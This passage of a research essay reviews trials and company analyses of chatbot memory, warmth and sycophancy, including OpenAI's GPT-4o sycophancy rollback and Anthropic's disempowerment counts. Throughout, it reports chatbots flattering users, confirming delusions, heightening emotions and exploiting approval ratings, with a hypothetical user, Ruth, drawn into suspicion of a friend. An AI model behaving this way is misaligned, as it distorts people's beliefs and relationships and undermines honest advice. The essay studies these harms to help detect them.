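The remaining differences come from exploratory analyses, which Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with a profile. The memory chatbot had no memories yet, so memories can't explain this. The researchers think the cause may be the instructions on how to personalise replies, which both chatbots had. Jain and colleagues suspected the same of their memory profiles. The profile group's willingness later rose by 0.05 points more per session than the control group's, which closed part of the gap.

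In a second exploratory analysis, a language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts that participants disclosed about themselves. The count rose by 0.16 per session in the control group and by 0.25 in the memory group. By the fifth session, that difference adds up to an extra 0.4 disclosures, on an average of about 3. Yet people in the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. If the difference is real, it could contribute to a feedback loop, because a user who discloses more gives the memory more to store.

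The memory group accepted about half a suggestion more than the control group from the plausible items on the paperclip list, but its agreement that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable was 0.22 points lower. With this many uncorrected comparisons, a few would probably reach significance even if personalisation had no effect.

In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and more useful. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but they did not randomise exposure. Nobody in the trial had only one session, so the changes may also have occurred because people came to like the study's routine or found the later topics more personal.

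A four-week trial had a similar result for memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked with a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. For about half of them, the chatbot received summaries of all earlier conversations. These participants clearly noticed. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember them, they answered 83.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 33.0 in the other half.

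The chatbot's memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found it, or on their emotional and social health after a month. But it did move them 3.0 points out of 100 towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and 4.5 points towards thinking that AI assistants seem conscious.

### How differently individuals changed

An appendix table in the DeepMind trial makes it possible to estimate how much individuals differed behind these averages. For measures taken every day, the researchers' statistical model fits a separate line to each participant:

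closeness = personal starting level + personal slope × session + noise

The average slope for closeness is 0.15 points per session. The table gives the variance of the personal slopes as 0.12, so their standard deviation is √0.12, or about 0.35. A slope of zero is therefore 0.15/0.35 = 0.43 standard deviations below the average. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about 33% of the participants, some 330 people, would have grown less close to the chatbot while the average participant grew closer to it.

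Slopes within one standard deviation of the average run from −0.20 to 0.50. Over the four steps from the first session to the fifth, the middle two thirds of participants would therefore have changed by between −0.8 and +2.0 points on a seven-point scale. The average change would be +0.6.

This is arithmetic on published numbers, and Akbulut and colleagues do not report a share of people drifting down. Strictly, the slope of 0.15 belongs to the control group. Using the slopes of 0.18 for memory and 0.13 for profiles changes the share to 30% and 35%. Other outcomes allow the same calculation:

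| Outcome | Average slope (control group) | Standard deviation of personal slopes | Share drifting down, if slopes follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 33% |
| Competence | 0.14 | 0.26 | 30% |
| Self-reported disclosure | 0.11 | 0.17 | 26% |
| Usefulness | 0.14 | 0.20 | 24% |
| Appropriateness | 0.00 | 0.20 | 50% |

On average, people's opinion of how appropriately the chatbot behaved did not change over five days. The statistical model implies that about half of them came to see its behavior as more appropriate and half as less, so the changes cancelled out in the average.

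These results don't show that personalisation changed anyone. People's feelings about almost any activity will diverge over five consecutive days, whether or not it adapts to them, and one bad session can tilt a line fitted to only five points. If memory had raised some people's slopes and lowered others', slopes would vary more in the memory group than in the control group. The table gives one variance for all three groups together, so it can't be used to check this.

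The assumption of a bell curve is also doubtful. Starting levels of closeness varied so widely (a standard deviation of 2.2 on a seven-point scale) that many people must have been near one end of the scale. Someone who every day picks the two circles that don't touch, the lowest rating, has a slope of zero and can't go lower. There may have been a large group of people whose ratings hardly moved. If so, fewer than a third were drifting down.

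### What a warmer or more flattering chatbot changed

Kirk and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a chatbot behaves as if it wants a relationship, with memory as a secondary question. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to this behaviour, and added or subtracted it in fixed amounts to create five versions. These ranged from a formal, distant chatbot to a warm one that joked, shared things about itself and claimed to have life experiences. When researchers set a chatbot's tone with written instructions, participants can usually make a cold one friendlier by asking. Changing the activations prevented this.

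At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. People with warm versions were also more attached to the chatbot. They reported 6.0 points more sadness when a week's conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. They were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and they rated the chatbot 14.5 points higher as a friend, a difference nearly five times the effect of memory.

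Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction research, but they don't claim that participants became addicted. Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. The topic had a small effect on emotional health, which was 0.06 standard deviations worse at the end of the month among people who talked about personal matters than among people who debated UK policy. Comparison with a separate group of 1,506 people, who had a single session and came back a month later, suggests that talking about policy may have helped people somewhat and that talking about personal matters may not have helped. However, the researchers had not assigned people to the two studies at random.

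The effects of warmth also peaked at moderate levels. A moderately warm chatbot produced more attachment than the warmest one, which some people may have found unsettling, so simply comparing warm and cold versions can be misleading. At the end of the month, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. This share did not differ significantly on average between the warm and cold versions, but only because many people also spent extra time saying goodbye to the coldest version, and they felt worse afterward.

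Unlike Akbulut and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues sorted individuals by how they had changed and compared the results between randomly assigned groups:

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked the chatbot more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |

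The last row is the worrying one, but its 23% is not by itself a sign of an unusual process. Across all the rows, 68% of people came to want the chatbot more and 41% came to like it less. If the two changes were independent, 0.68 × 0.41 = 28% of people would show both, which is more than the 23% who did.

The comparison between groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person ended up in the last row, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When a warm chatbot was combined with personal topics, there was one more for every 11 people. Most of the people in that row would probably have been there with a cold chatbot too. The test for warmth was one-sided, with a p-value of 0.025, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

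Warmth and flattery are hard to separate in this trial, because the warmer versions of the model also scored higher on a test of sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied flattery while keeping the tone the same. For three weeks, three groups of US adults discussed personal dilemmas with GPT-4o in 12 sessions of at least seven turns each. One group's chatbot was instructed to affirm the user's views, another's was neutral, and the third's was challenging. A fourth group had no chatbot. The analysis covers 1,364 people. The researchers wrote 16 topics for participants to choose from, each about something unwise the user was considering or had already done, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

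Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval. Even without instructions, the model tended to take the user's side, so Ibrahim and colleagues had to run each of the neutral chatbot's replies through the model a second time to remove leftover praise.

| Outcome | Flattering compared with neutral (standard deviations) | Status |
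|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the chatbot rather than friends and family for advice | +0.19, significant | Primary |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08, not significant | Primary |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01, not significant | Primary |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06, not significant | Primary |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20, significant | Exploratory, but preregistered |
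| Time spent with other people | −0.03, not significant | Not primary |

The two significant effects are small. Average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the flattering group and 5.70 in the neutral one. These averages can't show whether most people's satisfaction dropped a little or a few people's dropped a lot. Unlike the closeness analysis, this one doesn't report how much slopes varied between people. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to let slopes vary but used a simpler model, which their preregistration allowed if the more complex one failed to converge.

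Participants whom the chatbot flattered felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, and their ratings rose faster than those of the neutral group. The chatbot kept no memory between sessions, so the increase must have come from the participants. Switching memory off may therefore not prevent loops, because users still remember their earlier conversations.

The trial does not support every part of Ruth's story, though. In a separate preregistered experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people had become less satisfied because the chatbot had turned them against the people they were quarrelling with. After one conversation, people who used the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and tried just as hard to see that person's side. Repeated conversations might have a different effect, but the experiment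 directly tested the first step in Ruth's loop and found no evidence for it.

The researchers' preferred explanation is that the flattering chatbot raised people's standards. With the neutral chatbot, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the chatbot. With the flattering one, the gap was only 0.13 points. Statistically, this narrower gap accounts for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But the researchers randomized flattery, not the gap, so something else that flattery changed could have caused both the narrower gap and the drop in satisfaction.

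### What people choose for themselves

Most users decide how long to talk with a chatbot. The best-known trial on this point comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

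The latest version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. A March 2025 version had reported several, including slightly less loneliness and dependence with voice than with text. Those comparisons adjusted for how long people talked, which the assignment had changed. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. At six minutes a day, for example, the adjustment compares average voice users with unusually keen text users, so it loses the benefit of random assignment.

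The pattern was different when participants were compared by how long they chose to use the chatbot. Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes and ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Participants who talked for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than those who talked less, even after Fang and colleagues accounted for their starting levels. In the March version of the paper, the association was strongest for emotional dependence.

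This could be a sign of harmful loops, but it could also happen without the chatbot doing any harm. Suppose Ruth joins the study in good spirits and falls out with her sister in the second week. The quarrel leaves her lonelier, so she talks to the chatbot more. Her score from the first day cannot show whether loneliness led to more chatbot use or the reverse. Each may also increase the other, as they would in a loop. Like the DeepMind trial, the study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the average user would have been better off without one.

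In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely than the other participants to cite feeling understood as a reason, but no more likely to cite getting the most useful advice. Trials that assign people a chatbot style and a fixed amount of time with it leave out this part of the feedback loop, in which people who enjoy agreement seek out more of it.

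### When tailoring changed a decision

The long trials mostly measured how people felt about the chatbot, themselves or their social lives. Persuasion experiments are shorter, but they measure whether tailoring changes opinions and choices.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, used both prompt instructions and training to tailor political arguments to people's demographic details or initial opinions. According to Akbulut and colleagues, this tailoring had a small effect on persuasion compared with the effects of the model's size, its later training and the rhetorical strategy in its instructions.

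*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) is often cited for the opposite view, but its comparison of AI and human debaters doesn't by itself show how much personal information contributed. In the study's short online debates, an AI with demographic information about its opponent changed people's agreement more often than human debaters did, but a chatbot also differs from a human debater in many other ways.

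A financial experiment from September 2026 isolates tailoring much better. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. Real market data supported several rankings. The researchers decided in advance which of the six possible rankings the chatbot would argue for, regardless of the participant's choice. They independently varied two kinds of tailoring. Style tailoring matched the chatbot's manner to the participant's personality. Context tailoring framed its arguments around the participant's demographic details and values, while the recommendation and evidence stayed the same.

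Style tailoring had no reliable effect on the rankings. Context tailoring raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, which is 29 more people out of 120. It also roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the chatbot's ranking. Participants noticed the tailoring and said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the chatbot as more correct, trustworthy or likeable.

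The sample was small, and the plausible range for the change in odds is 1.23 to 3.38 times, so the true effect could be modest. The task also made it easier for the chatbot to influence people, because few people have firm views about companies whose names they don't know, and a person's values are relevant to how much risk to accept. People have usually held their political opinions for longer and can defend them better, which may be why tailoring had less effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Ruth's question about her friend falls somewhere between the two, because it has no agreed answer but she has years of evidence about it.

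Rahman and colleagues ran a single session and did not test a feedback loop, but their result distinguishes effects on decisions from effects on opinions of the chatbot. If tailoring can change people's choices without changing how they rate their adviser, the null results for closeness and likeability in the longer trials don't rule out changes in what people decide.

### Two readings of the null results

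The simplest reading is that personalisation does little. Two trials with a total of about 3,000 participants gave chatbots memory. People noticed it, but hardly anything else changed. The estimates are also fairly precise. In the DeepMind trial, memory added 0.03 points of closeness per session with a standard error of 0.03, so the plausible range is about −0.03 to 0.09. Even the top of that range would add less than 0.4 points over the study.

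Kirk and colleagues found that people rated warm chatbots as 13.2 points more personalised even when the chatbots remembered nothing. If an attentive manner already makes a chatbot feel personal, memory may add little.

The other interpretation is that the trials could not have produced or detected much of a personal feedback loop. Four features of the trials support this interpretation, some more strongly than others.

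| Trial | Talking time per person | Who chose the topic | Was memory varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 75–100 minutes in five days | The researchers, each day | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues | 100–200 minutes in four weeks | The participant, from 25 topics | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in three weeks | The participant, from 16 topics | No |
| Fang and colleagues | About 150 minutes in four weeks | Depended on the group | No |

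It is reasonable to object that the DeepMind trial was too short, but that objection is weaker against the study by Kirk and colleagues, whose participants had 20 conversations. Anyone who expects memory to matter only after several months has to explain why the first month shows so little effect. A better objection is that participants spent too little time talking to the chatbot. Someone who uses a chatbot for an hour a day reaches the average participant's monthly time with ChatGPT by the third day.

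The fixed topics seem more important, because a memory of earlier conversations is most useful and most dangerous when the user returns to the same subject. Ruth's loop depends on her asking about the same friend again, with slightly more suspicion each time. In the DeepMind trial, the chatbot introduced a new topic every day and had instructions to keep the conversation on it, so a suspicion from one day had little chance to grow the next.

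The trials also did not train any model on its participants' approval, so they did not reward the chatbots for exploiting what they knew about people. Such training is the mechanism behind the targeting that Williams and colleagues found in simulation. In a pilot with 119 people, the DeepMind researchers saw the model heighten the emotions in some conversations, and they changed the instructions for all groups to prevent it. This was responsible, but it means that the trial tested memory in a chatbot they had already made safer. Akbulut and colleagues themselves suggest that memory and sycophancy could strengthen each other and recommend studying them together, but none of these four trials randomly varied both.

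Most of the tests compared means, which can hide effects on individuals. Ibrahim and colleagues did check whether some people were especially susceptible to flattery, but its effects on the study's primary outcomes did not differ significantly with the strength of a person's social network, their agreeableness or their earlier trust in AI advice. This is some evidence against the idea that a small, lonely minority accounts for the average effect, although a sample that can only just detect an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations would miss all but large differences between subgroups.

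The first reading is better supported for people's average feelings about a chatbot over a few weeks, and anyone who claims that memory alone makes a big difference now has the burden of proof. The results provide much less evidence about what users come to believe about the people in their lives. None of the four trials measured trust in a particular friend as a main outcome, so Ruth could have taken part in any of them, lost trust in her friend and still given ordinary answers.

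## What company metrics and counts of conversations miss

Trials follow a few thousand people for a few weeks, whereas chatbot companies hold records of hundreds of millions of users. If personal feedback loops change some of these users, those records may already contain the evidence. But companies mostly use them to measure approval, grade replies and count types of conversation, and all three could miss a user like Ruth.

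### How a flattering model passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Before its release, the update got generally good results in offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy.

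The only objections came from some of the expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model. They reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on favourable figures from real users over a few testers' impressions. By Sunday 27 April, it could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

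A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI had just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and the A/B test judged the result using the same kind of ratings, along with usage patterns and side-by-side preferences. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and testing, and adding participants would only have measured their approval more precisely. The new signal and several other changes, including one to memory, had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

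In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", where Claude might distort the user's beliefs or where the user hands over moral judgements or personal decisions to it. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was also above average when the transcript suggested that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, probably because many of them said they regretted it.

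So ratings can reveal harm that the user notices. Ruth might press thumbs down if she regretted sending a message the chatbot had drafted to end the friendship, but she would see no reason to complain if it had convinced her that the friend had never liked her. Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings apply to whole conversations and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply, so the pattern doesn't prove that people prefer harmful answers.

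Return visits have the same weakness as ratings. If Ruth phones her friend and they make up, she has one less reason to open the app. If she grows more suspicious, she comes back every week, and without the friend she has more free evenings to spend on it. A company that counted only return visits would judge the second outcome to be better.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try models early. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help if people tire of flattery after a few weeks, but it could backfire with users the chatbot has persuaded. In the invented example, Ruth's approval over ten weeks was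 highest when the chatbot had changed her mind.

### Safety tests and slow changes

With a later update to GPT-5, OpenAI added tests for some of the problems it had missed. They measure whether the model produces disallowed content when a user seems unhealthily attached to it or shows signs of delusion. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so they are good for comparing models, but their error rates don't describe ordinary use. Like other tests of replies, they don't measure how months of conversation affect a user.

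Li and colleagues argue that trajectory neglect, the underestimation of such slow harms, happens when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They attribute it to three obstacles.

Ruth's gradual loss of trust is hard to notice because it leaves no single document that someone could copy and show to a colleague, as a dangerous answer does. Causes are also hard to establish, since heavier chatbot use can lead to isolation, result from it, or both. A researcher who follows Ruth has to decide which outcome to measure, for how long, against what baseline, and how large a change matters. Searching many subgroups for hidden harm can also produce false alarms.

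The thesis is most useful as a warning against concluding that a chatbot is safe for sustained use because a sample of its replies contained nothing unacceptable. Testing over several turns doesn't solve this if the tester grades only the final answer. Li and colleagues do not claim that slow harms are as severe as catastrophes, and they point out that advice is often supposed to change people. They do not estimate how many harmful trajectories current tests miss.

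They also consider the objection that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. In response, they would require more evidence for a persistent personal adviser than for a tool with one narrow task. This is sensible, but a general assistant can be both. Ruth may have installed hers to help with spreadsheets and later started asking it for personal advice.

Companies have begun to test longer histories. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI has also developed "safety summaries" to help recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so the company could not have judged the feature's value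 from approval ratings alone. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, but not a user who is only becoming suspicious of her friend.

### From a small share to a large number

Companies also count how often users show signs of trouble, and OpenAI published such estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025. The third column of the table applies them to 800 million weekly users, a figure that Sharma and colleagues cite as a lower estimate.

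| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would count some people twice.

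OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure and that its detection system produces false positives. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 0.01% of users really have signs of psychosis, and that the system catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.009% + 0.06% = 0.069% of users, almost exactly the published 0.07%, but only 13% of those flagged would really have signs of psychosis. The published share could also be too low. If the system had no false positives but missed half of all cases, the true share would be 0.14%.

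A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If the same 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis every week, the yearly share is also 0.07%, but if they are different people each week, it could reach 52 × 0.07% = 3.6%. The two situations call for different responses, since the first involves a small group in lasting difficulty and the second a much larger group with brief episodes.

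Neither total would measure an effect of ChatGPT. Some people with psychosis use chatbots, so the share would be above zero even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

Sharma and colleagues counted conversations instead of people. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of disempowerment potential. The most common severe kind was reality distortion, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion or presented made-up information as fact. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

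Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An overall average therefore mostly reflects conversations with little at stake, such as those about programming. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, those beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt, which is what Ruth asks about.

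The ratings are fairly rough. Opus 4.5 came within one level of a human's rating in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels. A system that always answered "mild" would come within one level on every case except the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture, not precise rates.

### Whether anyone changed, and why

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm as well as the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations, they found evidence that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. They think they probably missed many cases, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But errors by the rating model could have inflated the number. A transcript also begins with the user's first message, so it can be hard to tell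 how much of a belief the user already held.

Anthropic's next large count came closer to Ruth's situation. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, someone wanted advice about what to do in their own life. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the advice conversations and in 25% of those about relationships.

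The relationship cases number about 1,100 conversations. They are 25% of relationship advice, 3% of all advice and 0.18% of the full set of 639,000, so the choice of denominator can make the same problem look common or negligible. Definitions also affect the rate. Sharma and colleagues' figure for relationships is 8%, but it includes only moderate and severe cases, and their scale classes ordinary sycophancy as "mild".

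Keeping one conversation per user stops heavy users from dominating the results, but it also removes the information needed to detect a loop. Suppose Ruth and many others each have four conversations about a relationship in a month, and a quarter of all these conversations are sycophantic. If sycophancy occurs independently in each conversation, about 0.4% of users (0.25⁴) have four sycophantic conversations. If it depends entirely on who the user is, 25% do. A sample with one conversation per user would show the same 25% rate of sycophantic conversations in both cases.

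Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. If Ruth tends to push back whenever the chatbot defends her friend, she may get sycophantic replies more often than the average user. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

Tracking the counts over time doesn't reveal the cause either. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, so they may have been partly responsible. But the rise continued gradually over several months, which a release alone would not explain. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the new models may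 have made fewer obvious mistakes, so that the rated sample contained a smaller share of complaints about mistakes and a larger share of personal conversations. A shift towards riskier subjects doesn't fully account for the rise, because rates also increased within those subjects.

Some of these explanations involve feedback between users and the chatbot, and others only a change in who presses the button. Telling them apart would require following the same people over time.

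The counts have still been useful to the companies. Anthropic studied how people push back in relationship conversations and wrote training scenarios based on what it found. It then gave newer models the first part of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, to test whether they would change course. It used this test to measure the halving of sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.7. Sycophancy also fell on subjects the scenarios didn't cover, but Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the scenarios, because other things changed between models too.

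OpenAI estimates that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the type of problem. Clinicians who compared the new replies with GPT-4o's found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones, though they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A company can correct a type of reply without knowing how many people those replies have harmed. But halving the rate of sycophantic replies could mean that every user sees half as many, or that half of the affected users see none and the rest see as many as before.

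### Patterns that privacy rules remove

Sharma and colleagues grouped and described conversations with Clio, a system that Anthropic built so that its analysts could study how people use Claude without reading their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. An algorithm sorts summaries with similar meanings into clusters.
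3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and another check removes any that still contain private information.

The minimum sizes exist because a description of a very small cluster could identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that Clio would remove.

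A pattern that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000 would appear about ten times in a sample of 100,000, too few to meet the minimum of 50 for its own cluster. A sample of about 500,000 would be expected to contain 50 examples, but the algorithm would still have to group them together. If it mixed them into a large cluster about friendship advice, the description would probably not mention them. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even ones with serious consequences.

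The minimum number of accounts is the bigger obstacle to detecting personal feedback loops. Ruth might have 60 conversations about her friend, enough to pass a minimum of 50 conversations. But if the algorithm gave them their own cluster, Clio would discard it because they all come from one account. More likely, the algorithm would scatter them among thousands of other people's conversations about friends, and nobody could see that they belong together or in what order they took place.

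The minimum cluster sizes limit what analysts can learn about the conversations behind a percentage such as the 0.076% for severe reality distortion. They don't distort the percentage itself, because a model rates each conversation individually before the clustering begins.

Clio's accuracy figures also come mostly from common subjects. In the main test, it recovered the topics of about 19,500 invented conversations with 94% accuracy, but these covered only 20 broad topics, or nearly 1,000 per topic. When reviewers checked summaries of real conversations, the most common error was leaving out some of the requests in long chats that covered several subjects. If a user mentions her friend at the end of a long evening of other questions, the summary could leave that out.

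Companies can detect harm that isn't visible in any single chat. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum sizes and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. It found a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam this way, even though none of their individual conversations broke its rules.

The spam stood out because many accounts were doing the same thing. To find Ruth's loop, an analyst would have to compare one account's conversations in order, which outsiders couldn't do without the company's logs. The analyst would also have to examine months of someone's private worries. Li and colleagues warn that this kind of safety work must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and the minimum sizes are a reasonable protection against that. But because of those minimums, the published results can't be used to rule out rare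 or personal patterns.

### Surveys and the self-chosen dose

Surveys can reveal effects that never appear in a chat, such as whether someone still sees their friends. In April 2026, the American Psychological Association surveyed more than 1,200 psychologists, according to Hindustan Times. Of these, 36% said patients had become dependent on a chatbot, and 15% said patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions.

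These are shares of psychologists, not of patients. If every psychologist had 50 patients, and those in the 15% each had one such patient while the others had none, 0.3% of all patients would be affected. The survey is a useful warning from people who know their patients well. But the patients were all already seeing a psychologist, and the survey had no comparison group of similar patients who did not use chatbots. Some of those who developed delusions might have done so anyway.

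Researchers will find such a comparison group increasingly hard to assemble. So many people use chatbots every week that those who never do probably differ from users in age, occupation or attitude to technology, and any of these could explain a difference in well-being. Surveys of current users also miss people who have stopped. The remaining users look healthier if others left because a chatbot upset them, and worse if others left because it solved their problems.

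Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve this problem, because people choose how much they use the chatbot. Suppose lonely people start at 7 on a ten-point loneliness scale and chat for 30 minutes a day, sociable people start at 3 and chat for 5 minutes, and the chatbot lowers everyone's loneliness by 0.02 points for each daily minute of use. The lonely group ends up at 7 − 0.6 = 6.4 and the sociable group at 3 − 0.1 = 2.9. Heavy users would be 3.5 points lonelier in a survey, and a careless reader would conclude that the chatbot caused the difference. If the sociable people were the heavy users instead, a harmful chatbot could look beneficial.

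Fang and colleagues' month-long trial illustrated that adjusting for how lonely people were at the start solves only part of this problem. People also choose when to use a chatbot and what to ask it. If Ruth brings up her friend only on evenings when she already feels let down, a daily diary would show her feeling worse on those evenings even if the conversations cheered her up. A researcher who followed her for a year would still need a way to vary her chatbot use independently of her mood.

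### Users who cannot compare notes

OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o within three days, partly because users complained. The update had changed the model for everyone at once. Personal feedback loops are much harder for users to recognise in one another's experience. Ruth's chatbot may encourage her doubts about a friend while another user's encourages his faith in a bad business partner. If the two compared transcripts, they would find different subjects and opposite advice, and they might not realise that both came from the same tendency to agree with the user.

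The philosopher Silvia Milano and colleagues named this problem "epistemic fragmentation" in a 2021 paper on targeted online advertising. When each person sees different content, people can't compare what they saw and may not notice that they share a harm. By contrast, everyone who passes a misleading poster sees the same claim, and any of them can complain on behalf of the rest.

Li and colleagues similarly argue that a tailored chatbot exchange may be visible mainly to the user and the company, whereas many people can inspect a public post. The user may not see the stored profile that shaped a reply. An outside reviewer who reads the reply without the conversation history can miss that it repeats an assumption from weeks earlier, such as the idea that Ruth's friend treats her badly.

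Some people who developed delusions did later share their chat logs, which allowed researchers to study them, and others told their stories to journalists. But their experiences had been dramatic enough for them or their families to connect the trouble with the chatbot. Ruth's chatbot would always have sounded reasonable, so even after her friend stopped calling, she might see no reason to show anyone the transcript.

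## How experiments could detect effects on individuals

A randomised trial can reveal changes that don't show up in its averages if researchers also compare how individuals' scores vary and how they shift over time. Cancellation, dilution and reshuffling each produce a different pattern in the data. Other designs interrupt the feedback loop to test whether it caused the change.

### Comparing more than the average

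Suppose half of a large sample of people like Ruth use a chatbot with memory for a month, and the other half use the same chatbot without it. Everyone rates their trust in a friend before and after. If memory makes some people more trusting and others more suspicious, the final ratings should be more spread out in the memory group.

Researchers use the same idea to study whether antidepressants help some patients more than others. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* compares the spread of two arms with the log variability ratio:

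lnVR = ln(SD₁/SD₀) + 1/(2(*n*₁ − 1)) − 1/(2(*n*₀ − 1))

Here SD₁ and *n*₁ are the standard deviation and number of people in the treated arm, and SD₀ and *n*₀ are those in the control arm. The last two terms correct a small bias and cancel when the arms are the same size. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.12, lnVR would be 0.11.

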